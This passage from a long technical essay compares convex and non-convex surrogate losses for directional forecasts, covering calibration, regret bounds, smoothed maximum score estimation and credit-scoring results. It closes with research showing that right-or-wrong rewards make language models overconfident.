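In the two-outcome example, p is 0.6, so minimizing any of the four losses gives the forecast "up", which has the lower expected 0-1 loss. The expected logistic loss falls from 0.693 at a score of zero to 0.673 at a score of 0.405, and the expected hinge loss falls from 1 at a score of zero to 0.8 at a score of 1.

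Calling "up" still loses money, but a forecaster with a logit model can switch to "down" without retraining. The score of 0.405 converts to a probability of 0.6, which is below the trader's cutoff of 2/3. A hinge score of 1 could mean any probability above one half, so a forecaster who used the hinge loss would have to retrain with a loss weighted by the size of the move.

### Which convex losses favour the better call

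Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, define a minimum requirement for a surrogate loss, which they call classification calibration. Whenever p differs from one half, restricting the score to zero or the wrong sign must raise the lowest achievable expected loss. This property is unrelated to whether a forecaster's quoted probabilities are calibrated. They prove that a convex loss is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there.

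The proof that this is sufficient starts from the slope of the expected loss at a score of zero, which is p × φ′(0) − (1 − p) × φ′(0), or (2p − 1) × φ′(0). If a rise is more likely than a fall and φ′(0) is negative, the expected loss falls as the score moves up from zero. Because the expected loss is convex, every negative score must then be worse than zero, so the best score is positive. The slopes at zero of the hinge, logistic, exponential and squared losses are −1, −1/2, −1 and −2, so all four meet the condition. The hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1, but this doesn't matter because the proof needs a derivative only at zero.

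A loss with a kink at zero can fail to produce a directional forecast. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals e^(−2m) for negative margins and e^(−m) for positive ones. It is convex and falls steadily as the margin rises, and a forecaster might well design something like it to discourage wrong calls. In the two-outcome example, raising the score slightly above zero changes the expected loss at a rate of −0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2, and lowering it changes the expected loss at a rate of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.8. The best score is therefore exactly zero, which gives no direction. The same is true for every probability between 1/3 and 2/3, a range that includes nearly all daily forecasts of share prices.

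### From surrogate loss to hit rate

Calibration guarantees that a model predicts the more likely direction only when the model minimizes the expected surrogate loss. No forecaster reaches that minimum with a finite sample, so in practice forecasters need to know how close to it a model must get.

Consider one case first, and let θ = |2p − 1| be the gap between the probabilities of the two directions. Making the worse call raises the expected 0-1 loss by θ, which is 0.2 in the two-outcome example. By convexity, the cheapest score that doesn't give the better call is zero, so the worse call also adds at least the difference between φ(0) and the lowest expected surrogate loss. For the hinge loss this is 1 − (1 − θ) = θ. For the logistic loss it is

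½ × [(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)],

which is never less than θ²/2.

Now average over all cases. Better calls add nothing to the excess 0-1 risk and can only add to the excess surrogate risk. For the hinge loss, then,

excess 0-1 risk ≤ excess hinge risk.

For the logistic loss, the average of the squared gaps is at least the square of their average, so

excess 0-1 risk ≤ √(2 × excess logistic risk).

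Bartlett and colleagues prove the general version and show that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every distribution. To guarantee a hit rate within one percentage point of the best possible, a forecaster needs an excess loss below these levels.

| Loss | Least excess from a worse call | Excess loss that guarantees 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.01 |
| Logistic | about θ²/2 | 0.00005 |
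| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²), about θ²/2 | 0.00005 |
| Squared margin | θ² | 0.0001 |

The logistic figure of 0.00005 is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is less than one ten-thousandth of the 0.6931 nats lost by a forecaster who quotes 50% every day. The bound is nearly exact in a market where the probability of a rise is 0.505 every day. A model whose score is always just below zero has an excess loss of 0.00005 nats in that market, but it makes the worse call every day and is right 49.5% of the time instead of 50.5%. Even a useful signal may lower the logistic loss only slightly. If the probability of a rise is 0.53 every day, a forecaster who knows this and quotes 53% instead of 50% lowers the loss by 0.0018 nats.

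Reaching an excess loss of 0.00005 takes a lot of data. By the standard large-sample approximation, a correctly specified logit with k coefficients has an average excess loss of about k/(2n) after training on n observations. With three predictors and an intercept, this falls to 0.00005 after 40,000 days, or 160 years of trading. With ten years of data it is 0.0008, which guarantees a hit rate within 4 percentage points of the best.

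The hinge loss has a much looser requirement, but this doesn't make it the better choice for weak signals, because its guarantee improves at the same rate as that of a correctly specified logit. A model trained on n observations generally gets within something like 1/√n of the lowest expected hinge loss. The logit's excess loss shrinks as 1/n, but its guarantee depends on the square root of that excess, which is also 1/√n.

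Both are also worst cases. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) notes that the square-root bound becomes linear if the probabilities stay away from one half, which statisticians call Massart's noise condition. If the probability of a rise were never between 0.4 and 0.6, each forecast of the less likely direction would add at least a tenth as much to the excess logistic loss as to the excess 0-1 loss. An excess logistic loss of 0.001 nats would then guarantee accuracy within one percentage point of the best possible. This condition might hold for a medical test, but it is unlikely to hold for daily returns.

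### Smooth losses with a linear bound

Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* that a smooth convex loss can have a linear bound. Every convex loss previously known to have one had a kink, and researchers suspected that smooth convex losses could do no better than a square-root bound. The construction starts with an entropy-like function of the probabilities, like the one that generates the logistic loss, and adds a term built from the lowest 0-1 loss achievable at each probability, which has a kink at one half. Convex conjugation turns the sum into a loss function and the kink into a straight segment. The resulting loss is smooth everywhere but has no curvature near the point where the predicted direction changes.

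Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, give explicit formulas for losses of this shape. Their logistic version is

- −m + 1 + 2 ln 2 for margins between −1 and 1
- 2 ln(1 + e^(1 − m)) for margins above 1
- 2 ln(1 + e^(−1 − m)) + 2 for margins below −1.

The pieces meet with the same slope. As with the hinge loss, the excess 0-1 risk is at most the excess surrogate risk. In the two-outcome example the best score is 1.405, the sum of the hinge loss's best score, 1, and the logistic loss's, 0.405. Subtracting 1 gives the log-odds, from which a forecaster can recover the probability. Cao and colleagues also prove that their losses yield consistent probability estimates, which some earlier researchers had thought incompatible with a linear bound.

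To check the rates, Mohri and Zhong computed the excess 0-1 risk and the excess surrogate risk for a coin with a probability of heads between 0.5001 and 0.6. The excess 0-1 risk was proportional to the excess linear-core loss, but to the square root of the excess logistic loss. When they shrank the linear part of the linear-core loss almost to nothing, the excess 0-1 risk became proportional to the square root of that excess loss too.

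The calculation uses exact expected losses, with no sample and no noise, so it gives little evidence about which loss would do better on 1,000 noisy days. Cao and colleagues point out that a loss with a linear bound can't be strongly convex, meaning its curvature can't stay above some positive level everywhere. Curvature allows a small sample to estimate the coefficients precisely, so the excess loss that goes into a linear bound may be larger. Mohri and Zhong's experiments on real data use images and text. On a set of images with corrupted labels, their loss beat the multiclass version of the logistic loss by 2.6%.

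### Where the guarantee stops

All of these bounds measure excess risk against the lowest loss that any function of the predictors could reach, so they guarantee good calls only if the model can come close to that loss. A linear score often can't. An example with ten days of data and one predictor shows what can go wrong.

| x | Number of days | True direction |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | up |
| −1 | 4 | down |
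| 1 | 4 | up |
| 10 | 1 | down |

The best linear rule predicts "up" when x is positive and is wrong only on the two days with extreme values. If we instead fit a linear score by minimising a convex loss φ, the best intercept is zero because the data are symmetric, so the score is w × x. At w = 0, the slope of the total loss with respect to w is φ′(0) times the sum of direction × x over the ten days. That sum is 8 × 1 − 2 × 10 = −12. Since φ′(0) is negative for any calibrated convex loss, the slope is positive and the minimum lies at a negative w. The fitted rule therefore predicts "down" when x is positive and is wrong on eight of the ten days.

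The logistic loss gives w = −0.13 and the hinge loss gives w = −0.10. At w = −0.10, the eight ordinary days each have a hinge loss of 1.1 and the two extreme days have none, for a total of 8.8. At w = 1, the ordinary days have no loss, but the two extreme days have 11 each, for a total of 22. The linear-core loss fails in the same way because it is also convex with a negative slope at zero.

This example is a version of a construction in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012). They show that, for any convex loss, moving the ordinary points closer to zero and making the extreme ones rarer can make the best line wrong as rarely as one likes while the fitted line is wrong almost always. They credit Long and Servedio with essentially the same result in 2008 for boosting, the family of methods that includes AdaBoost.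 Long and Servedio studied label noise, in which some of the recorded directions are wrong. If the two extreme days among our ten are recording errors, the true pattern is perfectly linear, and two wrong labels are enough to reverse the fit.

A forecaster can often prevent this failure. Capping the predictor at ±3 changes the sum to 8 − 6 = +2, which gives w the right sign and leaves two wrong calls. If the extreme days are real, adding x³ as a second predictor lets the model call all ten days correctly.

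Ben-David and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't require the model to contain the best possible rule. Scale the predictors so that no observation is more than 1 from the origin, and suppose that some linear rule with a weight vector of length at most B has a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of cases. A hinge fit is then wrong on less than (B + 1) × ν of the cases. This holds because the good rule has no hinge loss on most cases and at most B + 1 on the others, the fitted rule can't have a higher average, and the hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss. In the ten-day example, B is 10 and ν is 0.2, so the limit is 220% and guarantees nothing. If only one day in 100 were extreme, the limit would be 11%.

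No convex loss can improve on the hinge loss's guarantee by more than a factor of two. The logistic loss behaves much like the hinge loss when B is large. For the squared hinge loss, which is the squared loss without the rise beyond a margin of 1, the worst case grows with B². For the exponential loss it grows exponentially, which is a good reason to avoid that loss when the data may contain extreme values or recording errors.

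Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong took another approach, using what they call H-consistency bounds, where H is the set of models the forecaster is willing to use. In the general form stated by Mohri and Zhong, each side of the inequality adds a "minimisability gap" to the excess loss over the best model in H. This gap is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single model in H can reach and the average loss from choosing the best model in H separately for each value of the predictors.

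In the ten-day example, H is the set of linear scores. A separate linear score for each x could make every call correctly with no hinge loss, so the gaps are simply the lowest averages that a single line can reach, 0.2 for the 0-1 loss and 0.88 for the hinge loss. The hinge fit is wrong 80% of the time and has the lowest hinge loss in H, so the bound reads

(0.8 − 0.2) + 0.2 ≤ 0 + 0.88.

The inequality holds, but it would allow a fitted rule's error rate to be 68 percentage points higher than the best line's. H-consistency bounds reflect the limits of a restricted model better than the older bounds do, and they are informative when the gap is small. They guarantee little to a forecaster whose rigid model fits the data poorly.

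### Fitting the decision directly

The ten-day example is contrived, so it doesn't show how much a convex loss gives up in more ordinary conditions. Elliott and Lieli compared logit with their maximum utility estimator, which chooses the coefficients whose calls would have earned the most in the training sample. With equal costs, as in the first simulation below, this is the maximum score estimator. They searched for the coefficients with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse step to escape a local optimum.

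In their first simulation, the log-odds of a rise are −0.5x + 0.2x³, with x spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5. The probability of a rise crosses one half at about −1.58, 0 and 1.58. They trained each model on 75 observations, tested it on 5,000 and repeated this 500 times. The second simulation has two predictors, 500 training observations, a cutoff of 3/4 and a probability curve that no logit in the comparison can match. The table shows the test results as a percentage of what a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have earned.

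| Simulation and model | Logit | Direct fit |
|---|---|---|
| First, linear score (wrong form) | 37.0 | 50.3 |
| First, cubic score (right form) | 73.1 | 67.1 |
| First, a statistical test chooses linear or cubic | 52.7 | 57.3 |
| Second, cubic score (wrong form for logit) | 60.1 | 81.4 |

In the first simulation, rises and falls are equally common overall, so these percentages are shares of the best rule's advantage over a coin toss. The best rule's hit rate is about 59.4%. The linear logit's 37% share means a hit rate of roughly 53.5%, and the direct fit's 50.3% share means roughly 54.7%.

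More data wouldn't solve the linear logit's problem. By symmetry, its threshold settles at zero, where it captures only about a third of the available advantage. A threshold at either 1.58 or −1.58 would capture about two thirds, but the logit doesn't settle there because the steep part of the curve at the edges determines the fit. The direct fit can reach these better thresholds, though with 75 noisy observations it often doesn't.

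The cubic logit had the best result in this simulation, but a careful forecaster would usually have kept the linear form, because a standard test at the 5% level rejected it in only about a third of the samples. Choosing the logit's form with this test still gave worse results than the direct fit.

Lieli and White, in *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles*, applied the same method to 1,000 consumer loans that a German bank made around 1980, of which 300 went bad. Approving a loan is effectively a directional forecast, since it pays only if the probability of repayment is above a cutoff, which depends on the loan's size, length and interest rate. Lieli and White trained a linear score on 600 loans, tested it on the other 400, and averaged the results over 250 random splits. The last column follows approximately from their approval and repayment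 rates.

| Rule | Profit per applicant in training (DM) | Profit per applicant in testing (DM) | Right decisions in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, one cutoff for all loans | 10.40 | −4.30 | 63.6% |
| Logit, cutoff set by the loan's terms | 19.60 | 9.41 | 62.9% |
| Direct fit, cutoff set by the loan's terms | 51.21 | 16.12 | 62.5% |

The direct fit earned about 70% more than the logit with the same cutoffs, but made slightly fewer correct decisions. Ranking the three rules by profit reverses their ranking by hit rate. This is evidence for training on the payoff when payoffs vary from case to case, but not evidence that direct fitting improves the hit rate. About two thirds of the total improvement, DM 13.71 of 20.42, came from giving the logit the right cutoffs, which required no new training method. The profits are partly hypothetical because the data didn't include interest rates or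 the amounts recovered from defaulters, so Lieli and White had to assume both.

### The case for the logistic loss

The loan results suggest that the logistic loss's main advantage is that it produces probabilities. A bank that changes its lending terms, or a trader whose estimate of the average fall goes up, can move the cutoff without retraining the model. A hinge fit or a direct fit is tied to the cutoff it was trained for. Probabilities also show which calls are close to 50-50, so a trader can bet less on them or stay out of the market.

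The logistic loss also suits linear models better than the hinge loss does. If the log-odds are linear in the predictors, the score that minimizes expected logistic loss is linear too, so a logit can reproduce it. The score that minimizes expected hinge loss jumps from −1 to +1 where the probability crosses one half, which a linear score can't do. The classical guarantee therefore doesn't cover a linear hinge fit, even when the log-odds are linear.

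The choice among the smooth losses matters less when signals are weak. At a probability of 0.53, the score that minimizes expected loss is 0.120 for logistic loss and 0.060 for both exponential and squared loss. For the probabilities found in daily returns, these scores are almost exact multiples of one another, so the three losses will usually produce similar directional forecasts unless the predictors contain extreme values.

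Short samples favour the logistic loss too, if the model is roughly right. The hit rate lost to a misplaced threshold shrinks as 1/n for a correctly specified logit, but only as n^(−2/3) for the maximum score estimator. In Elliott and Lieli's cubic models with 75 observations, both methods had a form flexible enough to make every call correctly, but the logit had a slightly higher hit rate, about 56.9% against 56.3% for the direct fit. The direct fit also overfitted more. In training it earned 226% of what the true probabilities would have earned on the same data, compared with 139% for the logit, so a forecaster choosing between them on training results would have picked the worse one.

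## Smoothing the step itself: sigmoid and other non-convex surrogates

A convex loss keeps growing as a wrong call gets worse, so two extreme days in ten can reverse a fitted rule. A forecaster can avoid this by replacing the step in the 0-1 loss with a smooth curve that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises. One very bad call then adds little more to the loss than any other wrong call. But a curve that levels off at both ends isn't convex, so gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, and most of the practical advice is about avoiding the bad ones.

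### Four ways to round off the step

The usual choice is the sigmoid loss,

1 / (1 + e^(γm)),

where m is the margin and γ is the scale, which sets how closely the curve follows the step. In the two-outcome example, a score of s has an expected sigmoid loss of

0.6 − 0.2 / (1 + e^(−γs)).

The expected loss is 0.5 at a score of zero and falls towards 0.4, the lowest expected 0-1 loss, as the score grows. Minimising it pushes the score towards "up", but no finite score is best. Multiplying each day's loss by the size of the move, as the GMADL loss for return forecasts does, changes the minus sign to a plus, so minimising the loss pushes the score towards "down".

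Let θ again be the gap between the probabilities of the two directions. Predicting the less likely direction adds θ to the expected 0-1 loss and at least θ/2 to the expected sigmoid loss, so the excess 0-1 risk is at most twice the excess sigmoid risk. Smooth convex losses must be specially constructed to have a linear bound like this.

The tanh loss, (1 − tanh(γm))/2, is the sigmoid loss at twice the scale, so any difference in their results comes from the scale. Other cumulative probability curves, such as the normal or the Cauchy, also have the right shape.

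The ramp loss is a capped hinge loss. Subtracting max(0, −1 − m) stops the hinge loss from growing once the margin m is below −1, and halving the result puts it between 0 and 1. Because the ramp loss is one convex function minus another, a forecaster can train on it by solving a series of convex problems. In each one, the days whose margins were below −1 in the previous solution no longer affect the boundary. Hasan and Pal (2015) report in *A New Smooth Approximation to the Zero One Loss* that earlier researchers trained faster this way than with an ordinary support vector machine.

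Hasan and Pal's own loss is a modified logistic loss that keeps the probabilities. They mix the logit's probability with a fixed prior, as if the forecaster had seen α extra rises and β extra falls on top of n real observations:

probability of "up" = α/(α + β + n) + n/(α + β + n) × 1/(1 + e^(−γs)).

The loss is the logarithmic score of this probability and is called the Beta-Bernoulli loss, after the distributions behind the formula. With α = β = 1 and n = 100, the probability is at least 1/102, so the loss on any one forecast is at most ln 102, or about 4.62.

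| Loss | m = −30 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, scale 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Tanh, scale 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Ramp, halved | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Beta-Bernoulli, scale 1 | 4.62 | 2.07 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Logistic, for comparison | 30.00 | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

In the two-outcome example at scale 1, the Beta-Bernoulli loss has a finite best score of 0.414, which converts back to the true probability of 0.6. A trader with a cutoff of 2/3 can therefore still use the model, but couldn't use one trained on the sigmoid or the ramp.

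### What a sharper curve costs

A larger scale brings the loss closer to the count of wrong calls but leaves less gradient to train on. The table gives the size of the slope at three margins.

| Loss | Loss at m = −1 | Slope at m = 0 | Slope at m = −1 | Slope at m = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, scale 1 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Sigmoid, scale 5 | 0.993 | 1.25 | 0.033 | 7 × 10^−11 |
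| Sigmoid, scale 20 | 1.000 | 5 | 4 × 10^−8 | 7 × 10^−43 |
| Logistic | 1.31 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

Even at scale 1, a forecast with a margin of −5 produces a gradient about 150 times smaller under the sigmoid loss than under the logistic loss. This is useful if that day's data is a recording error. But if the model started with poor parameters, the days it gets most wrong do almost nothing to correct them.

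Suppose the scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1. At scale 1, the slope is at least a tenth of its maximum on practically every day. At scale 5, this is true of about 53% of days, and at scale 20 only 14%. At a large scale, each training step therefore depends mostly on the few days near the boundary, which makes the gradient noisy. *Novel and Efficient Approximations for Zero-One Loss of Linear Classifiers* (Ghanbari, Li and Scheinberg, 2019) warns that in ranking problems a large scale makes the gradients oscillate enough to cause numerical trouble.

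### Reaching a good minimum

The first remedy is to standardise the score, so that a given scale has the same effect on every dataset. Without this, a model that forecasts returns as decimals may produce scores around 0.01. Over that range the sigmoid at scale 1 is almost a straight line, 1/2 − m/4, so minimising it amounts to maximising the average margin. Extreme days then dominate the fit, as they do with a convex loss.

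It also helps to start training from a logistic or hinge fit, because most forecasts are then already reasonable and few days lie far on the wrong side, where the surrogate's slope is close to zero.

The third remedy is to sharpen the curve in stages. In the six-day example, the average 0-1 loss had a local minimum between thresholds 1 and 2, and the best threshold was between 4 and 5. At scale 1, the sigmoid loss has only one minimum, near 4.34, and gradient descent reaches it from 1.5. Raising the scale to 10 then moves the threshold to 4.5. If the forecaster instead starts at 1.5 with a scale of 10, the threshold stays there because the gradients from the days at x = 1 and x = 2 cancel.

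Hasan and Pal build on an earlier algorithm of this kind, SLA (smooth 0-1 loss approximation). It starts from a hinge fit and a small scale, then repeats these steps.

1. Run gradient descent until it stops.
2. Try a grid of larger changes to each coefficient in turn, and go back to step 1 if one of them lowers the loss.
3. Multiply the scale by a fixed factor, reduce the range of the grid, and start again.

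Staging doesn't guarantee the best rule. Hasan and Pal reproduce results in which SLA made 13 mistakes on a breast cancer dataset and 27 on a heart disease dataset, while a branch-and-bound search found rules that made 10 and 25. SLA did better than the search on two other datasets, with 89 mistakes against 95 and 156 against 161.

A forecaster should also restart from several points, because a convex fit can be a bad starting point. In the ten-day example from the discussion of convex losses, the best rule has a positive coefficient w, but the logistic fit gives −0.13. From there, gradient descent on the sigmoid loss at scale 1 goes to a local minimum at w = −0.21, where the total loss is 4.64. The loss has a local maximum at w = +0.21, and descent from any higher starting value leads to the correct rule, with the total loss approaching 2. The ramp loss has the same problem when training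 starts from the hinge fit. No margin there is below −1, so the series of convex problems ends at the first step with eight wrong calls.

Hasan and Pal compared the methods on four medical datasets totaling 2,066 cases. The table shows how many mistakes linear rules made in total. The tuned version also chooses the algorithm's settings, such as the range of scales, by cross-validation.

| | Logistic | Hinge | Sigmoid (SLA) | Beta-Bernoulli | Beta-Bernoulli, tuned |
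|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all cases | 329 | 326 | 300 | 294 | – |
| Testing | 348 | 348 | 368 | 354 | 340 |
| Testing, 10% noise added | 422 | 425 | 463 | 374 | 359 |

The sigmoid made 9% fewer mistakes than the logistic loss in training but 6% more in testing. The tuned Beta-Bernoulli loss was slightly better than the logistic loss on clean data and much better on noisy data. Hasan and Pal note that the sigmoid did better in the original SLA experiments with noise, and they suspect that the difference comes from tuning separately for each dataset. On a spam classification task with 350,000 web pages, the tuned Beta-Bernoulli loss had an error rate of 6.56%, against 7.26% for the logistic loss. With a few hundred observations, a forecaster who trains on a smoothed error count without careful tuning will probably lose accuracy.

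### Why the size of the score has to be fixed

Multiplying every coefficient by 10 leaves every call unchanged but changes the sigmoid loss, because it has the same effect as multiplying the scale by 10. If the coefficients' size is not constrained, the optimiser can therefore sharpen the curve by enlarging them, and may do so before the boundary is in the right place. It can also flatten the curve by shrinking them, which is how the bad minimum at w = −0.21 arises.

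The remedy is to fix the size of the coefficients so that only the forecaster can change the scale. One option is to require the coefficient vector to have length 1. Ghanbari and colleagues approximate this with a penalty of λ(1 − ‖w‖²)², which is zero when the length is 1. Econometricians usually set the first coefficient to +1 or −1, as in the mixed-integer program, so the others are ratios to it. *Smoothed quantile regression processes for binary response models* (2013) warns against reading these ratios as ordinary regression coefficients. This normalisation also requires the first predictor to affect the direction.

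In the ten-day example, the constraint leaves only w = 1 and w = −1 to compare. At scale 1 their total losses are 4.15 and 5.85, so the correct rule, w = 1, has the lower loss. At scale 0.2 the losses are 5.36 and 4.64, and the wrong rule has the lower loss because the curve is again nearly straight. A forecaster therefore has to try both signs again as the curve gets sharper.

### The smoothed maximum score estimator

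Horowitz worked out in 1992 how sharp the curve should be. His smoothed maximum score estimator replaces the step in Manski's maximum score formula with a smooth function K that rises from 0 to 1, and chooses b to maximise

Σ (Y − 1/2) × K(b′X / h),

with the first coefficient equal to +1 or −1. The bandwidth h is the inverse of the scale, so a small bandwidth means a sharp curve.

In *The ET Interview* (2024), Horowitz explains that the bandwidth has to shrink as the sample grows, because with a fixed bandwidth the estimator doesn't converge to the right coefficients. Suppose there is one evenly spread predictor and the step is smoothed with a ramp. The fitted threshold is then the point where the probability of a rise, averaged over all predictor values within h of that point, equals one half. If the probability rises by 0.2 per unit above the true threshold but by 0.1 per unit below it,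 the average around the true threshold is more than one half. The fitted threshold is therefore 0.17h too low, however many days are in the sample.

If the probability curve has no such kink, the bias is proportional to h². About n × h days fall inside the window, so the random error is of order 1/√(nh). Setting the two equal gives h = n^(−1/5) and an error of n^(−2/5). Horowitz's survey *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) gives this as the slowest rate under his conditions. A hundred times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 6.3, compared with 4.6 for the unsmoothed estimator and 10 for a correctly specified logit.

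Smoother probabilities allow a faster rate. According to *Distributed Estimation and Inference for Semi-parametric Binary Response Models* (2022), the best bandwidth with p predictors is of order (p/n)^(1/(2a+1)) and the error is of order (p/n)^(a/(2a+1)), where a measures smoothness. These match the rates above when a = 2 and p is fixed. As a increases, the error approaches n^(−1/2), but when a is above 2, K has to go below 0 and above 1 to cancel the extra bias.

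Unlike Manski's estimator, this one has an approximately normal distribution in large samples, but it needs extra smoothness assumptions and a bandwidth that doesn't shrink too quickly. *Smoothed quantile regression processes* requires n × h³ to keep growing as n grows. Otherwise, the curvature of the smoothed objective, which standard errors depend on, is too noisy to estimate. With 2,500 days, or about ten years of daily data, and h = n^(−1/5), n × h³ is only about 23, so the confidence intervals may be unreliable.

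For a standardised score, n^(−1/5) is 0.33 with 250 days and 0.21 with 2,500, which correspond to scales of about 3 and 5. The theory leaves out a constant that depends on the data, so these are only starting values for cross-validation. They suggest using a moderate final scale for a few years of daily data, and that a scale of 100 would lose most of the benefit of smoothing.

The suitable bandwidth changes if the probability jumps at the boundary, say from 0.4 to 0.6. *Asymptotic normality of a linear threshold estimator in fixed dimension* (2020) studies this case with a normal curve and uses bandwidths that shrink faster than n^(−1/2) but slower than 1/n. With 2,500 days, the bandwidth would be between 0.0004 and 0.02, again ignoring constants. A rule such as a central bank's published trigger might produce such a jump, but most market predictors probably don't.

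### Random calls and noisy scores

The sigmoid loss is also exactly the expected 0-1 loss of a model that chooses its forecast at random, calling "up" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γs)) and "down" otherwise. This model is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^(γs)) before a rise and 1/(1 + e^(−γs)) before a fall. In each case, this probability is 1/(1 + e^(γm)), the sigmoid loss.

In the two-outcome example, a model that calls "up" 60% of the time is wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Always calling "up" lowers this to 0.4. Training on the expected loss therefore pushes the model towards making the same call every time, even when the outcome is uncertain.

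Another way to make a random call is to add noise to the score and take the sign of the result. Logistic noise gives the sigmoid loss, and normal noise gives a loss shaped like the cumulative normal curve, Φ. Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2022), in *EXACT*, use normal noise to train a model on its expected accuracy. Their model adds noise to one score per class. With two classes, the probability of a right call is Φ(m/(√2 × σ)), where m is the right class's score minus the other's before noise is added, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score. The trained model makes its calls without noise.

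The EXACT paper illustrates its method with three points: −0.25 and 0 in the lower class, and 0.25 in the upper class. A threshold between 0 and 0.25 classifies them all correctly, and EXACT finds 0.125. The logistic loss puts the threshold at 0.7 and the hinge loss puts it between 0.75 and 1, so both misclassify the upper point. They do so because the example fixes the slope of the score at 1, whereas a logit with a free slope would separate the points perfectly.

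Karpukhin and colleagues use several of the remedies already described. For linear models, they reduce the noise σ from 10 to 0.01 during training. When they let the model learn σ, it fell too quickly and training ended at a poor local optimum. They standardise the scores within each batch, because only the ratio of score to noise affects the loss. They also cap the margin, so that increasing it beyond a certain point doesn't reduce the loss further. When the noise is large, the normal curve is nearly straight, and a straight line with a cap is a hinge loss. Training therefore starts close to a convex problem, and the loss approaches the count of wrong calls as the noise falls.

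The experiments compared linear models trained with each loss on ten standard datasets, some with more than two classes. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in training and then in testing.

| Dataset | Logistic | Hinge | EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder bands | 80.1 / 72.2 | 79.9 / 74.4 | 87.4 / 77.2 |
| Car | 94.5 / 92.2 | 93.6 / 92.8 | 96.7 / 95.2 |
| Breast cancer | 98.7 / 95.6 | 98.9 / 96.5 | 99.0 / 97.4 |
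| Audit risk | 99.2 / 98.7 | 100.0 / 97.1 | 100.0 / 96.7 |
| Average of all ten | 94.2 / 92.8 | 94.1 / 92.9 | 95.3 / 93.4 |

EXACT's average lead over the logistic fit is 1.1 points in training and 0.6 in testing. The test lead comes entirely from two datasets, and on the other eight the logistic fit is ahead by 0.2 points on average. Each result is the mean of five runs with different random seeds, which doesn't measure how much the results depend on the choice of test cases. With neural image classifiers, EXACT has the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons, usually by less than a point.

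### Expected error when the scores are normal

Ghanbari and colleagues get a smooth loss without choosing a scale. Instead of adding noise, they use the spread of the data. If a linear score is normally distributed before rises, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and before falls, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, its expected 0-1 loss is

P(rise) × [1 − Φ(μ₁/σ₁)] + P(fall) × Φ(μ₀/σ₀).

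For example, suppose rises and falls are equally common, and the score averages +0.1 before rises and −0.1 before falls, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The expected loss is then 0.46, a hit rate of 54%.

The means and standard deviations of the score follow from the coefficients and from the means and covariances of the predictors. A program computes the predictors' means and covariances once, and after that the amount of computation in each training step doesn't depend on the number of observations. The predictors needn't be normal, because a sum of many of them is often close to normal.

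On nine simulated datasets with normal predictors, which fit the method's assumption, it was more accurate than logistic regression on eight, by up to 3.8 percentage points. On 21 real datasets, logistic regression had higher test accuracy on 14, lower on six, and the same on one. Most of the differences were small, but on a forest-cover dataset with 581,012 cases, the new method was only 55% accurate and logistic regression was 76% accurate. The new method was often much faster on large problems. The largest saving was on a set of 72,309 documents, where it took 264 seconds and logistic regression took 1,368.

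Extreme values can make the formula favour the wrong rule. In the ten-day example, the predictor averages −1.2 before rises and +1.2 before falls, with a standard deviation of 4.4 in both cases. The formula gives the reversed rule an expected error of 39%, but that rule is wrong on eight of the ten days. Financial predictors often have extreme values, and the sum of only a few predictors may not be close to normal. If the predictors also have the same covariances before rises as before falls, minimising the formula gives the same rule as linear discriminant analysis.

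### Language models rewarded for right answers

A language model already draws its answers at random, so reinforcement learning can train it on expected accuracy by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this makes a model overconfident, and most of the evidence supports this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model on factual questions and found an average gap of 37 percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Adding a Brier score to the reward cut the gap to 3 points and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1% instead of 63.0%. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found a similar problem in forecasts of news events. When they rewarded accuracy alone, the model's Brier-type score was worse than if it had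 always stated zero confidence. When they rewarded the Brier-type score alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The sum of the two rewards worked best. But Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, trained a model to predict the speed of computer programs and found that a right-or-wrong reward slightly reduced calibration error, from 0.44 to 0.41. Adding a Brier score reduced it to about 0.34. Even strictly proper rewards can differ in practice. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five. The one most like the 0-1 loss, which put most of its weight on cutoffs near one half, had the largest calibration error, 0.095 against 0.043 for the logarithmic score. However, they trained only one model with each reward for that comparison.

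## When ordinary squared error already gives good directional calls

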